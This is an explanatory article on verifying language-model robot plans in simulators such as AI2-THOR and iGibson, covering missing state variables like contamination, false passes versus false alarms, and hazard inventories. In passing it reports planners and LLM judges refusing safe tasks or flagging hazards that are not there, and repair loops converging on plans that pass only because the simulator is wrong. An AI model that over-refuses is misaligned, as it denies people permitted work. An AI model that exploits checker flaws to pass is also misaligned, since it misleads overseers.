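# Checking robot plans in simulation when the simulator cannot represent cutting, cooking or imported objects

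## How a simulator is used to check a robot's plan

A robot that takes orders in ordinary language usually works in two layers. The upper layer decides which steps to take and in what order, such as fetching the knife, slicing the onion and putting the knife down. The lower layer turns each step into movements of the arm and gripper. In much recent work the upper layer is a large language model, which can write a plausible list of steps for almost any household request, but the steps are not guaranteed to be possible or safe. Operators therefore run a plan check before the robot moves. They test the steps in a simulator, or against a simpler model of the world, and use the result to decide whether the robot may carry them out.

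### The loop

The language model receives the request, a description of the scene and a list of skills. A skill is a named action that the robot can carry out, such as PickupObject or SliceObject. The model returns a plan, which is a sequence of skills with their objects specified. The simulator starts from a copy of the scene and executes the skills in order, producing a new description of the scene after each one. A checker then evaluates those descriptions. It may be a few fixed tests, such as whether the gripper touches anything it should not, or a set of logical rules about what must always or never be true. Some systems instead use a language-model judge, which is a second language model that assesses whether the simulated result is correct and safe.

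The robot receives only plans that pass the checker. A plan that fails is either rejected or returned to the language model with the reason, and the model tries again, up to some limit. Fixed rules take little compute and give the same answer every time. But *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, points out that they can be trusted only where the criteria, the estimated state and the assumed physics match the real task.

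*Trust the PRoC3S* (Curtis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes PRoC3S, a system from MIT in which GPT-4 writes short programs for a robot arm at a table. Each program leaves some numbers open, such as how far from the centre of a bowl to set a block down. The system samples values for those numbers, runs the resulting plan in a physics simulator and checks the states for poses the arm cannot reach, collisions, unstable grasps and unstable placements. If every run has a violation after a fixed number of samples (1,000 for most tasks), the system sends GPT-4 the two most common violations and the steps where they occurred.

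One request was to put a green block in a bowl. An orange block sat on top of the green one, and the model's first program didn't account for it. The simulator reported a collision between the gripper and the orange block at the first step, and the second program moved the orange block out of the way before reaching for the green one. The system solved 7 of 10 such problems with this feedback and 2 of 10 without it.

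The system was then run 20 times with a real arm. It found no plan in one run, and the plans from the other 19 passed the simulator. Of those plans, 14 worked, three ended in a failed grasp and two ended in a collision. The arm did not try to replan after these failures. The laboratory's announcement, MIT CSAIL's *Teaching a robot its limits to complete open-ended tasks safely*, describes a possible future home robot that handles requests like "make me breakfast". That is a bigger step than it sounds, because PRoC3S represents a block's state only by its type, colour and pose, and none of the four tests checks whether an egg is cooked.

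### A knife and an onion

An object state is a property of an object that can change, such as its position, its temperature, or whether it is whole or cut. The state of the scene is the set of all object states at one moment. A skill has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The transition model is the rule the simulator uses to compute the next state from the current state and a skill. It is a function $T: S \times A \to S$, where $S$ is the set of possible scene states and $A$ is the set of skills.

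Here is the three-step plan written out in full. The preconditions are those that *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) gives for a robot with one arm.

| State | Skill just executed | Preconditions of that skill | Hand | Knife | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | none (start) | none | empty | on counter | whole |
| $s_1$ | PickupObject(knife) | hand empty, knife nearby | holds knife | in hand | whole |
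| $s_2$ | SliceObject(onion) | hand holds a slicing tool, onion nearby | holds knife | in hand | sliced |
| $s_3$ | PutObject(knife, counter) | hand holds a movable object, counter nearby | empty | on counter | sliced |

The transition model produces each row from the row above it. If the first two skills are swapped, the run stops immediately, because SliceObject requires a knife in the hand and the hand is empty. The completed plan permanently changes only one entry, the onion's, from whole to sliced.

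In this table, the rule for SliceObject changed one label to another without simulating a blade or any force. The transition model in PRoC3S is instead a physics engine that calculates motion and contact. The checker uses both transition models in the same way, giving them a state and a skill and getting back a new state.

### Running, reaching the goal, doing no harm

A plan check can test whether each step can run, whether the plan reaches its goal, and whether anything harmful happens on the way or afterwards. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines these tests exactly for a plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that leads through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$. The plan is executable if every state $s_{i-1}$ satisfies the preconditions of the next skill $a_i$. It reaches the goal if the last state $s_T$ satisfies the goal. It is safe if the whole sequence of states satisfies the safety constraints.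 The paper's verifier checks preconditions first, then safety, then the goal, and labels the result by the first failure. In one example, a robot must tighten two nuts, starting with nut 1. A robot that starts with nut 2 breaks this rule, even though it can execute every step and ends with both nuts tight.

The onion plan has a similar problem. If the goal is a sliced onion, the plan could stop at $s_2$ and succeed while the robot is still holding a knife. Only a safety rule about putting knives down would make this plan fail.

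A robot can reach its goal in simulation while breaking safety rules. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked plans for 91 long household tasks against safety rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever the stove is on, it is eventually turned off". Plans by Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the goal 87.1% of the time and did so safely 76.3% of the time. In a second simulator with more detailed physics, GPT-5 reached the goal in 59.2% of runs and did so safely in only 30.8%, though the low-level controllers that carried out its actions caused some of the failures. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control robots, cites a comparable result for learned robot policies, where between 38% and 56% of successful runs in one kitchen simulator violated at least one safety clause.

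The timing of a check also matters. *IS-Bench* (2025), a household safety benchmark on which the agents safely completed fewer than 40% of tasks, uses two kinds of condition, which *EMBGuard* (2026) explains. Process conditions must hold immediately before an action. For example, the blender must be out of the sink before the risky step begins. Termination conditions apply only to the final state. A latent failure is an error that blocks no step and shows only later, such as one that makes someone ill after $s_3$. Neither kind of condition catches it unless some state from $s_0$ to $s_3$ records its cause.

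A checker can also miss harm that occurs between two recorded states. A skill like "go to the laboratory" moves the robot in a single step, so the checker examines only the start and end states, not the corridor between them. *GARV* (2026) tested 12 plans with this flaw. As written, they broke no rule, and a monitor accepted all of them. When the system expanded each plan into its route on a map, every route entered a forbidden construction area, and the monitor rejected all 12. It still accepted 14 harmless plans. Because the 12 plans were built to contain the flaw, they show that it exists but give little evidence of how common it is.

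Readers of published results should check what "unsafe" means in each paper. In *SafeInferCom* (2026), for example, the verifier returns "unsafe" both when a robot breaks a safety rule, such as by starting a fire, and when it breaks a precondition, such as by trying to slice with an empty hand. On the paper's standard benchmarks, the label mostly means a broken precondition.

### False passes and false alarms

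The check can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a plan that the check judges safe but that causes harm in reality. A false alarm is a plan that the check judges unsafe or infeasible but that would have been safe. The five failed PRoC3S plans are not all false passes by this definition, because a gripper that closes on air beside a block wastes time but does no harm. The two collisions are closer to false passes.

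A false pass costs whatever the harm costs: a burn, a fire, a damaged arm, a family with food poisoning. Some of that is beyond repair. A false alarm costs a refused request, another round of planning or a few minutes of somebody's attention. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) treats wrongly refused tasks as a loss of availability, which seems the right way to see it, since a robot that refuses everything is perfectly safe and useless. (Its vocabulary can mislead. There a "false positive" is an unsafe task that the system failed to reject, where many readers would expect the phrase to mean a needless alarm.)

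If harm is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, accepting a plan makes sense only when the chance of harm is below about 1 in 100. After a false alarm, nobody learns that the plan was fine, because the robot never carries it out. A false pass does produce evidence, but with a latent failure that evidence may be a stomach ache the next day that nobody connects with the robot.

### Where simulation and reality part

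The sim-to-real gap is the difference between what happens in the simulator and what happens when the robot carries out the same plan in reality. When checking a plan, it helps to separate three sources of this gap.

The simulated state may be missing a variable. The onion table has no column for what is on the blade. If the knife had just cut raw chicken, every row would be the same, so a checker that uses only those rows must give a clean knife and a dirty one the same verdict. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, describe this with a mapping $\phi$ from real states to simulated ones that merges or discards detail. Their example is a two-legged robot that a simulator reduces to a position and a velocity. Standing firmly and being about to topple become the same simulated state, although they call for different actions. *Safe Embodied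 AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives a household example of a cabinet door that looks accessible in the scene description but is jammed.

A transition rule can be wrong even when the simulator has the necessary variables. Suppose the simulator records where the onion is, but its rule for SliceObject leaves the slices in a neat heap where the onion stood. Real slices slide about, and some end up on the floor. Most robot simulators also treat objects as perfectly rigid, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), although objects such as sponges and tomatoes are soft.

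A simulator can also have the right variables and the right form of rule but an inaccurate parameter. For example, if it sets the friction between the gripper and a knife handle too high, a grip that holds in simulation may slip on the real knife.

Bad parameters, wrong rules and missing variables can overlap. If friction drops when a handle gets wet, someone tuning the simulator would see a bad parameter, while someone asking why the friction value keeps changing would see a missing variable, wetness. The categories are still useful because each needs a different repair. Engineers can measure a parameter, or test a plan under a range of values. When a rule is wrong because it rests on a false assumption such as rigidity, Aljalbout and colleagues warn that tuning may be ineffective, and they describe learned corrections that adjust the simulator's output. Neither repair supplies a missing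 variable, but Deng and colleagues recover some of the lost information by basing their corrections on the history of states and actions instead of the present state alone. In a kitchen that history is easy to keep, since the list of earlier skills already shows that the knife went through the chicken, but somebody still has to supply the rule that uses it.

The usual mathematical definition takes the missing-variable case for granted. Aljalbout and colleagues write the dynamics part of the gap as

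$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

The formula takes states $s$ and actions $a$ from the real world, compares what the simulator predicts next with what really happens, using some measure of difference $D$, and averages the results. It assumes that the simulator and the real world start from the same $s$. A simulator with no variable for contamination cannot take the real $s$ as input, and if engineers compare only the variables it does have, the measured gap can be close to zero even when the onion is unfit to eat.

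Even with a perfect simulator, two other errors can make a check give the wrong result. The robot's cameras may have misread the scene, so that the simulation starts from the wrong state. The checker may also use the wrong criterion, which *Physical AI* (2026) calls an objective gap. Its example is a test that gives credit when a part reaches the right depth in its socket, even if the part would not hold in a real fixture.

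### Plans and motor control

Most writing on the sim-to-real gap is about learned motor control, not plan checking. Engineers use a simulator to train a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements, and then move it to a real robot. Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, so the policy may come to depend on the simulator's mistakes and make physical errors on the real robot, such as overshooting, slipping or shaking. The best-known remedy, domain randomisation, varies properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy copes with a range of values. Deng and colleagues observe that most of this work assumes a simulator with roughly the right structure but the wrong parameters.

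High-level plans seem to transfer from simulation to reality more easily than low-level control. *Generative World Models of Tasks* (2025) argues that the gap between simulation and reality mainly affects the lowest layer, so a decision about when to pass a ball transfers better than the joint torques that make the pass. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) goes further and reports that policies for finding a way through buildings transferred better from a cruder simulator. This simulator ran much faster because it did not compute leg dynamics, so the policies learned from ten times as much data in less than half the time.

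Both results are believable, but neither carries over to cooking. Even a crude simulator represents the walls that a navigation decision depends on, but it doesn't track what a knife has touched, which matters when deciding whether to slice salad with it. Repeating the simulation with different friction values doesn't supply that missing information.

Plan checking has some of the same trouble as training. In a repair loop, the language model rewrites its plan until it passes in the simulator, and PRoC3S may draw a thousand sets of numbers until one passes. Both methods search for plans that pass, so they can settle on plans that pass only because the simulator is wrong. Li and colleagues describe this effect for searches guided by an imperfect judge, and add that nobody has yet measured it systematically for robot programs.

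## List what each hazard depends on, and whether the simulator has it

It helps to write down what each hazard depends on and then check whether the simulator represents it. If a variable is missing, more testing in the same simulator cannot make up for it.

### Two cutting boards, one simulated state

Suppose a robot plans to slice lettuce on a cutting board and serve it. In one kitchen the board is clean. In another, somebody cut raw chicken on it an hour ago and gave it a quick wipe. The simulator stores where the board is and what lies on it, so the mapping $\phi$ from real states to simulated ones gives the same result for both kitchens: $\phi(r_{\text{clean}}) = \phi(r_{\text{dirty}})$.

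1. The simulation starts from $\phi(r)$, the simulated version of the real scene $r$.
2. The transition model computes each later state from the simulated state before it and the next skill. The whole run therefore depends only on $\phi(r)$ and the plan.
3. The checker computes its verdict from that run and the plan.
4. Both kitchens have the same $\phi(r)$ and the same plan, so they get the same verdict.
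5. The salad is safe in one kitchen and unsafe in the other. If the verdict is a pass, it is a false pass for the dirty board. If it is a rejection, it is a false alarm for the clean one.

Randomising the simulator's parameters does not change this conclusion. The simulator may draw new values for friction or sensor noise in every run, but it draws them from the same distribution for both boards, because nothing in the simulated state distinguishes them. If the plan passes in 99% of runs with the clean board, it also passes in 99% with the dirty one, and extra runs only make that estimate more precise. A language-model judge has the same limit if it reads only the plan and the simulated result.

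Checking for this hazard requires information from another source, such as a log of the morning's cooking or an answer from the person in the kitchen. A list of the robot's earlier steps is not enough here, because it leaves out what a person did with the board before the robot started.

If the simulator has no variable for contamination, washing the board changes nothing in the simulation. This is a problem for planners that revise a plan until it passes, because a plan that includes washing scores no better than one that omits it, and scores worse if the planner prefers short plans.

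### The price of always washing the board

The checker can prevent the contaminated salad without knowing whether the board is dirty, by rejecting every plan that puts ready-to-eat food on a board the robot has not washed first. This rule needs only coarse facts about boards and skills. People run their own kitchens in much the same way, since they can't see bacteria either. The argument still holds, however, because the checker gives both boards the same verdict. Under this rule, it wrongly rejects the clean board instead of wrongly accepting the dirty one.

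How many false alarms the cautious rule raises depends on how common the hazard is. If 1 board in 20 is contaminated, the rule raises 19 false alarms for every bad salad it stops. If harm is again 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the rule is well worth using. In practice, false alarms matter even less, because the planner can add a washing step and resubmit the plan.

For other hazards, a cautious rule would reject many safe plans. If the simulator has no children in it, for example, the cautious rule for a hot stove is never to turn it on. Rejections also add up across rules. If ten cautious rules each reject 5% of safe plans, independently of one another, only about 60% of safe plans pass all ten ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

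A cautious rule also needs something in the simulator to trigger it. One safety rule in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* is triggered when a knife has touched both raw meat and a vegetable, so it is never triggered in a simulator without raw meat. A cruder rule about unwashed boards would be, provided the simulator has boards and a washing skill.

The same paper tested its system on 210 kitchen tasks. The full system, in which a logical checker explains each rejection to the planner, produced no hazardous plans but refused 20.2% of the safe tasks. With one attempt and no checker, the language model refused 16.5%. When the checker marked plans invalid without explaining why, refusals rose to 33.0%, so a good part of the unnecessary refusals comes from rejections that don't tell the planner what to fix. The tests used scene descriptions that a person had corrected by hand,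 so a robot working from its own cameras would probably do worse.

Language models can be cautious in a less controlled way. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eleven models that accept images could find hazards in simulated kitchens. Nearly all of them reported a hazard in more than half of the scenes where the researchers had planted none. An operator who uses such a model as the judge gets a high rate of false alarms that they didn't choose, and no assurance that the model will flag the board.

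### From the hazard to the field

The inventory should list the hazards first, then what each depends on, and then whether the simulator has it. A list drawn from the simulator's fields will include only hazards the simulator can already represent.

1. Name the hazard as a harm to someone or something, such as a diner who falls ill.
2. Write the proposition that must hold for the plan to be safe: no contaminated food reaches the table.
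3. List the variables in that proposition, here whether each item of food is contaminated. Add whatever carries the cause from place to place, such as the board, the knife and the robot's gripper.
4. Find the field in the simulator that stores each variable.
5. Find the rule that updates the field, and try it. Cut simulated chicken on the board, then read the board's field and see whether it changed.

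The last step is easy to skip. If no skill ever changes a field, a safety rule based on that field will either pass every plan or reject every plan.

For the second step, Zhan and colleagues sort safety rules into three classes of temporal-logic constraint, and each class demands something different of the simulator. A state invariant forbids a condition at every moment. Their example is that no paper towel may be near the oven while the oven is on:

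$$G(\text{OvenOn} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Nearby}(\text{Oven}, \text{PaperTowel}))$$

$G$ means "at every point in the run", so checking this formula requires the positions of objects in every state. A response or ordering constraint requires one event to follow another, as in $G(\text{OvenOn} \rightarrow F\,\text{OvenOff})$, where $F$ means "at some later point". Checking it requires only the order of events, which is often clear from the plan because turning the oven off is a listed step. A timed constraint adds a deadline, such as turning the stove off within ten minutes, and is meaningless unless simulated time passes at a realistic rate.

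Zhan and colleagues say that which of these constraints can be verified depends on the simulator's granularity. Checking a limit on force or heat exposure requires detailed physics. Of their two test environments, VirtualHome carries out symbolic actions directly, without simulating the physics in detail, while AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms used in many household benchmarks, has richer physics. They also state that passing their checks does not guarantee safety in the real world, partly because of unmodelled dynamics.

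The propositions themselves are often simplifications. "Nearby" stands in for "close enough to catch fire", and someone has to choose the distance. Even a simulator that has every field in the formula can give a wrong answer if a draught moves the towel.

Safety manuals are a better source for the hazard list than the planner's developers, who will tend to think of what they have already seen go wrong. For *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, three experts and a language model worked through about 40 safety documents in two days. The model drafted 124 rules, each with its source sentences, and the experts kept 92, some after edits. The 32 they rejected included hazards the model had inferred without support in the documents. Of the rules they kept, 22 concern fire and burns, 15 food safety and 11 chemicals. The rest cover electricity, equipment and general physical safety.

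### Seven kitchen hazards in AI2-THOR

Using those rules, the paper audited 210 kitchen tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks that runs in AI2-THOR and includes many tasks that a robot should refuse. About 45% of the hazardous situations came from a single, fairly obvious act, usually throwing, breaking, dirtying or dropping something. The poisoning category included tasks such as putting a mobile phone in the refrigerator or pouring wine into a bin, but none that tested whether a planner would wash a knife after cutting raw meat.

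The audit traced some of the gaps to the simulator. AI2-THOR has no raw meat, so no plan can spread bacteria from it. It has no children or pets, which rules out every hazard that involves one. A programmer can label a bottle as bleach but cannot change how the bottle looks, so the simulator offers no good way to test whether a robot can tell bleach from water by sight.

The percentages call for some caution because the paper's team had already corrected and partly relabelled the 210 benchmark tasks, and was offering its own rules as the remedy. The missing objects are harder to dispute. Yet the paper also reports tests of cross-contamination set in AI2-THOR. Its checker uses a separate symbolic description of the scene, which can hold facts that the simulator has no field for. A hazard that is "untestable" from the simulator's own state may therefore be testable when such a description is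 added.

The table applies the five steps to seven hazards. Its fourth column combines the audit with what Zhan et al. and Torres-Fonseca et al. managed to test in AI2-THOR.

| Hazard | What must hold | Variables needed | Does AI2-THOR have them? | What must update them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove left on | $G(\text{StoveOn} \rightarrow F\,\text{StoveOff})$ | stove on or off | Yes | the skills that switch the stove |
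| Paper towel beside a running oven | $G(\text{OvenOn} \rightarrow \neg\text{Nearby})$ | oven on or off, positions | Yes, once the plan runs; the list of steps is not enough | every skill that moves an object |
| Metal in a running microwave | $G(\text{MicrowaveOn} \rightarrow \neg\text{MetalInside})$ | microwave on or off, contents, material | Yes | the skills that switch, fill and empty it; the material stays fixed |
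| Pan left on the heat too long | $G(\text{StoveOn} \rightarrow F_{\le 10\,\text{min}}\,\text{StoveOff})$ | elapsed time | Only if simulated skills take realistic time | a clock |
| Raw chicken contaminates a salad | $G(\text{Served}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{Contaminated}(x))$ | contamination of food, board, knife and gripper | No: there is no raw meat | contact spreads it; washing removes it from tools, cooking from food |
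| Hot pan within a child's reach | $G(\text{Hot} \rightarrow \neg\text{ChildInReach})$ | position of the child, temperature of the pan | No: there are no children | a model of how children move |
| Bleach served as water | $G(\text{Served}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{Bleach}(x))$ | contents of the bottle, and its appearance | The label, but not the appearance | pouring moves the contents; the image must match them |

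Where the fourth column has a "no", the argument about the two boards applies, and the operator has to choose between adopting a cautious rule, adding a variable and leaving the hazard unchecked. A "yes" means only that the check could catch the hazard, provided that someone also writes the safety rule and the rule that updates the field is right.

### What happens when the simulator tracks contamination

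*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a simulated kitchen that has a variable for contamination but no physics engine. Each object is a dictionary entry that lists its fixed properties, changeable states and location. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract actions and objects from recipes on wikiHow and Instructables, then corrected the results by hand. This produced 77 actions and 262 objects, which combine into roughly 46,800 plausible interactions. The interaction count measures how much a planner can do in the kitchen and doesn't show how many hazards the kitchen covers.

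The executor checks a plan in two phases. In the first, it goes through the steps in order, tests each step's preconditions and applies its effects. A broken precondition counts as an immediate failure, but the run continues so that an early failure does not hide later ones. The effects include contamination, which no recipe mentions. Raw meat or an unwashed vegetable contaminates any surface it touches, and that surface contaminates the next food to touch it. In the second phase, the executor inspects the final state for latent failures: contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food, and appliances still running.

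Six language models each wrote plans for 100 recipes, which need 26.6 actions on average. The best model produced a plan with no failures for only 17 recipes. Latent failures appeared in 29% to 56% of plans, and 20% to 45% of plans contained at least one that no later step could undo. Most latent failures came from not tracking what had touched what. Models also omitted precautions that recipes don't state, such as washing a dirty egg before cracking it, and did not switch things off once the dish was ready. In one GPT-5.4 plan, the robot handled raw bacon, then bread and cheese with unwashed hands, and left the stove on.

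Lu and colleagues tried two remedies that change only the prompt. In the first, Self-Refine, the model writes a draft and revises it once against a checklist. In the second, which they call counterfactual foresight, the model predicts the effects of each step before committing to it and changes the step if it finds a hazard.

| Model | Plans with a latent failure, basic prompt | With Self-Refine | With foresight |
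|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 14% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46% | 39% | 37% |

The paper favours foresight, which cut the number of latent failures per plan by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6. Foresight was also far better at preventing immediate failures. GPT-5.4 wrote 54 clean plans out of 100 with foresight and 35 with Self-Refine. But Self-Refine left slightly fewer plans with a latent failure on both models, and that share is what matters to whoever eats the food. Both models also had more room to reason in the foresight runs, so their gains mix the effects of the prompt and the extra thinking. The other four models kept the same settings throughout, and for them foresight removed latent failures from 8 to 13 plans in every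 100, which is probably a fairer estimate of the prompt's own effect.

Both prompts also name the hazards that the executor checks for. The foresight prompt includes checks for whether the plan uses one cutting board for raw protein and vegetables without cleaning it, and whether it serves uncooked eggs. An experiment on GPT-5.4 suggests that the benefit comes from these safety checks. Latent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.55 per plan when the prompt contained only the safety checks, but were 1.13 when it contained only instructions to track the state. The prompt would presumably do much less to reduce a hazard it doesn't name, so it needs the same hazard inventory as the simulator.

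Lu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 plan one step at a time and see the simulated state after each step, a method called ReAct. Immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. They attribute the rise to feedback that didn't warn of latent failures, and to the extra steps the model took to get around obstacles, which created more chances to contaminate something. The executor was already tracking contamination, so a repair loop needs a simulator that also passes warnings about the hazards it tracks to the planner.

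These experiments date from March 2026, and new models have come out quickly since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, is already used as a robot controller. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, so the percentages above are a poor guide to how a current planner would do. A better planner makes false passes rarer by writing fewer bad plans, but if the simulator lacks the variable a hazard depends on, the check is no better at catching the bad plans that remain.

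The failure counts also depend on the executor's hand-written rules, not on real food. The executor treats any contact as contamination, but real contact doesn't always contaminate, so some of the failures would have hurt nobody. Two annotators agreed fairly well when sorting the latent failures by cause, but their agreement doesn't show whether a food inspector would object to the meal.

### Hazards that never reach the benchmark

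Researchers usually test plan checks on benchmarks that run in a simulator. This creates a selection effect, because benchmark builders have no way to score tasks that the simulator cannot run and so have to discard them.

*RoboWits* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this filter unusually openly. The benchmark tests whether two-armed robots can solve tabletop puzzles, such as getting a cube out of a container too narrow for the gripper. One language model proposes tasks and another audits them, partly for "simulatability". The auditor rejects a task if it needs physics that the simulator lacks, or an object for which the system can neither find nor generate a 3D model. Its instructions class anything involving thermodynamics or sticky materials as impossible to simulate, and separately rule out solutions that require breaking or tearing as infeasible. The audit therefore removes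 heating and most cutting before any robot attempts them, though one task with dough remains. The benchmark has 30 basic tasks, or 200 including variations.

For a benchmark about ingenuity this is a sensible filter. *RoboWits* makes no claim to measure kitchen safety. The trouble starts when people apply the same kind of filter to hazards and then read the score as a measure of safety in general. Let $q$ be the share of real hazardous situations that the simulator can represent, and let $m_{\text{in}}$ and $m_{\text{out}}$ be the shares that the check misses inside and outside that set. The overall miss rate is

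$$m = q\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,m_{\text{out}}$$

A benchmark in the same simulator measures only $m_{\text{in}}$. If the check relies on that simulator and has no cautious rules as a fallback, $m_{\text{out}}$ may be close to 1. With $q = 0.8$, a check could miss nothing on the benchmark and still miss one hazardous situation in five. The benchmark can't reveal these misses because it lacks the same variable as the check.

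Some results from *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* seem to show this effect. With no rules, 11.9% of the planner's final plans were hazardous. With only the rules drawn from safety documents, 11.0% were, and with only a short set of common-sense rules that the team wrote by hand, 1.0% were. Given the audit, the document rules probably made little difference because the benchmark consists largely of throwing and dropping things, so a rule about raw meat rarely applies. The result doesn't show that the two days spent on the documents were wasted.

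A hazard category's name can cover more than the simulator can represent. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues used statistics on real kitchen accidents to choose six kinds of hazard, including fire, spoilage and unsanitary conditions, but they had to build each one by moving objects and changing properties in AI2-THOR. Their unsanitary scenes involve an object on a dirty floor, a real hygiene problem that can be detected from the object's position alone. Doing well on these scenes is no evidence that a model can recognize the risk of bacteria on a board that looks clean. The researchers warn that simulations are "inherently simplified" and that their hazards may not capture what happens in real homes.

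The filter would be more useful for identifying hazards that the simulator cannot represent. In *RoboWits* the auditing model must give a reason for its verdict on each task and list the objects that cause difficulty. An operator could run the same kind of audit on hazards taken from safety manuals and keep the ones it rejects. The audit's notes on what the simulator lacks for each rejected hazard would provide most of what is needed to fill in the fourth column of the table. Someone would have to check these notes by hand against the simulator itself, since a language model may be wrong about what a given version can do.

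## Find out how the simulator represents cutting, cooking and spilling

Simulators with the same "yes" in the hazard inventory can represent a process very differently. One simulator marks a potato as cooked as soon as the microwave comes on. Another marks it as cooked only when it reaches a certain temperature. Only the second simulator allows a check to find a plan that takes the potato out too early.

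Simulators represent changes like this in roughly four ways, and many combine several of them.

| Representation | What happens to a chicken leg in the oven | What a checker can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only its position can change | The leg falls, or the arm hits the oven door | Anything that involves heat |
| A true/false flag, often with a new 3D model | "Cooked" becomes true | The plan never cooks the leg | Undercooking and burning |
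| A number with a threshold | The temperature rises, and "cooked" becomes true at 74°C | The leg comes out too early, or burns | A raw centre |
| A transition rule | The leg and the other ingredients disappear, and a finished dish takes their place | An ingredient or appliance that the rule requires is missing | Whatever the rule's conditions leave out |

### A knife that cannot cut

By default, a physics engine treats an onion as one solid body, so a knife stops at its surface. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) argue in *iGibson 2.0* that such simulators have skewed research towards tasks that need only motion and contact.

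The result of a plan check depends on how the checker treats contact between the knife and the onion. If it counts the contact as a collision, it rejects every plan that involves cutting. If it makes an exception for knives and food, the plan passes but the onion stays whole, so a later rule about the slices cannot be tested. A simulator that cannot represent cutting is still useful for detecting falling knives, tipping pans and shelves that the arm can't reach. PRoC3S needed little more than that for its tasks with blocks.

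### AI2-THOR: flags and ready-made pieces

AI2-THOR stores most changes as flags, fields that are either true or false. When the robot slices an apple, SliceObject destroys the apple and puts ready-made slices in the same place. The slices have the same total mass as the apple, and only resetting the whole scene brings the apple back. No blade moves, so the simulation can't show a knife slipping.

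SliceObject may work without the robot holding a knife. The AI2-THOR documentation lists two parameters for it: the object to slice, and a setting that lets the robot act on things out of view or too far away. The onion plan had the precondition that the robot hold a slicing tool. An operator who relies on that precondition should test whether the installed version of AI2-THOR enforces it, and add it to the checker if not.

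The destroyed apple can also make the checker wrongly reject a plan, because its record stays in the scene description with its last position and the field isSliced set to true. Suppose the robot slices an apple beside the stove and carries the slices to the table. A checker that forbids food near a hot stove will still detect the whole apple there and reject the plan, unless it skips objects that no longer exist.

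A language-model judge that looks at pictures may not be able to tell whether food has been sliced. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that accept images could revise household plans as they saw the results of each step in AI2-THOR. Sliced bread and lettuce often looked almost identical to whole ones, and the models frequently confused the two, so the team added code that nudges the pieces apart.

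They also overlaid a translucent hand on the image whenever the robot held something, because a mug in the gripper can look as if it is standing on the counter. Removing the hand lowered GLM-4.6V's success rate from 30.6% to 15.7% but barely changed GPT-4o's (23.4% to 22.7%). No model can recover a difference that the image barely shows, though newer models interpret images better than these. Reading the flag is therefore a better way for a checker to find out whether something is sliced than looking at the image.

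Cooking in AI2-THOR is also a flag, and once set it can't be unset. The command CookObject sets it, and so does contact with a heat source. For example, switching on a microwave with a potato inside makes the potato cooked. The documentation mentions no cooking time, so a plan that heats the potato for a second and one that heats it for an hour end with the same flag. A checker can therefore detect a plan that never cooks the potato, but not one that undercooks or overcooks it.

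The simulator gives every object, including pans, one of three temperatures: hot, cold or room temperature. A hot object returns to room temperature after a while. These values are enough for a rule about a pan that has just come off the burner, but they can't distinguish hot oil from oil that is about to catch fire.

Spills are harder to detect. A mug can hold water, coffee or wine, and it empties when it tilts more than 90 degrees from upright. The liquid disappears without leaving a puddle, so nothing in the scene becomes wet, slippery or scalding. A checker can catch some spills by rejecting any plan in which the mug's flag changes from full to empty when the mug isn't over a sink. But a real mug of coffee would spill if the robot carried it at 80 degrees, while the simulated mug stays full, so the checker also needs a rule about the mug's angle.

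The simulator has a similar gap for broken glass. A glass that hits something hard enough becomes broken and may shatter into visible pieces, but the simulator doesn't treat the pieces as objects. A checker can therefore reject a plan that breaks a glass, but it can't detect whether a shard landed in the salad or whether the robot cleared up the pieces. Users can also switch off automatic breaking for a whole type of object, which researchers may do to keep experiments tidy, so an operator should confirm that it is on.

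The simulator also represents dirt as a flag, which DirtyObject and CleanObject set. Running water cleans some objects automatically, without soap. The documentation describes no way for one dirty object to dirty another.

### iGibson 2.0: one number for each object

iGibson 2.0, a simulator from Stanford, replaces several of these flags with numbers. It can store a temperature, a wetness level and a level of dust or stains for an object, along with flags for whether it is switched on or sliced. Logical tests then turn the numbers into statements such as "cooked" or "soaked". The test for cooked food is

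$$T_{\text{cooked}} \le T^{\max} < T_{\text{burnt}}$$

where $T^{\max}$ is the highest temperature that the object has reached since the simulation began. Using the highest temperature is sensible, because a roast doesn't become raw again as it cools. It also means that a single time step above the threshold counts as much as an hour.

According to iGibson's *Extended States and Logic States*, by default an object counts as soaked once it has absorbed just one droplet of water, and it no longer counts as stained once half of its stain particles are gone. A plate with 49% of its stains left would therefore pass a rule that requires an unstained plate. The stain level itself is still available, so the rule can require it to be zero instead.

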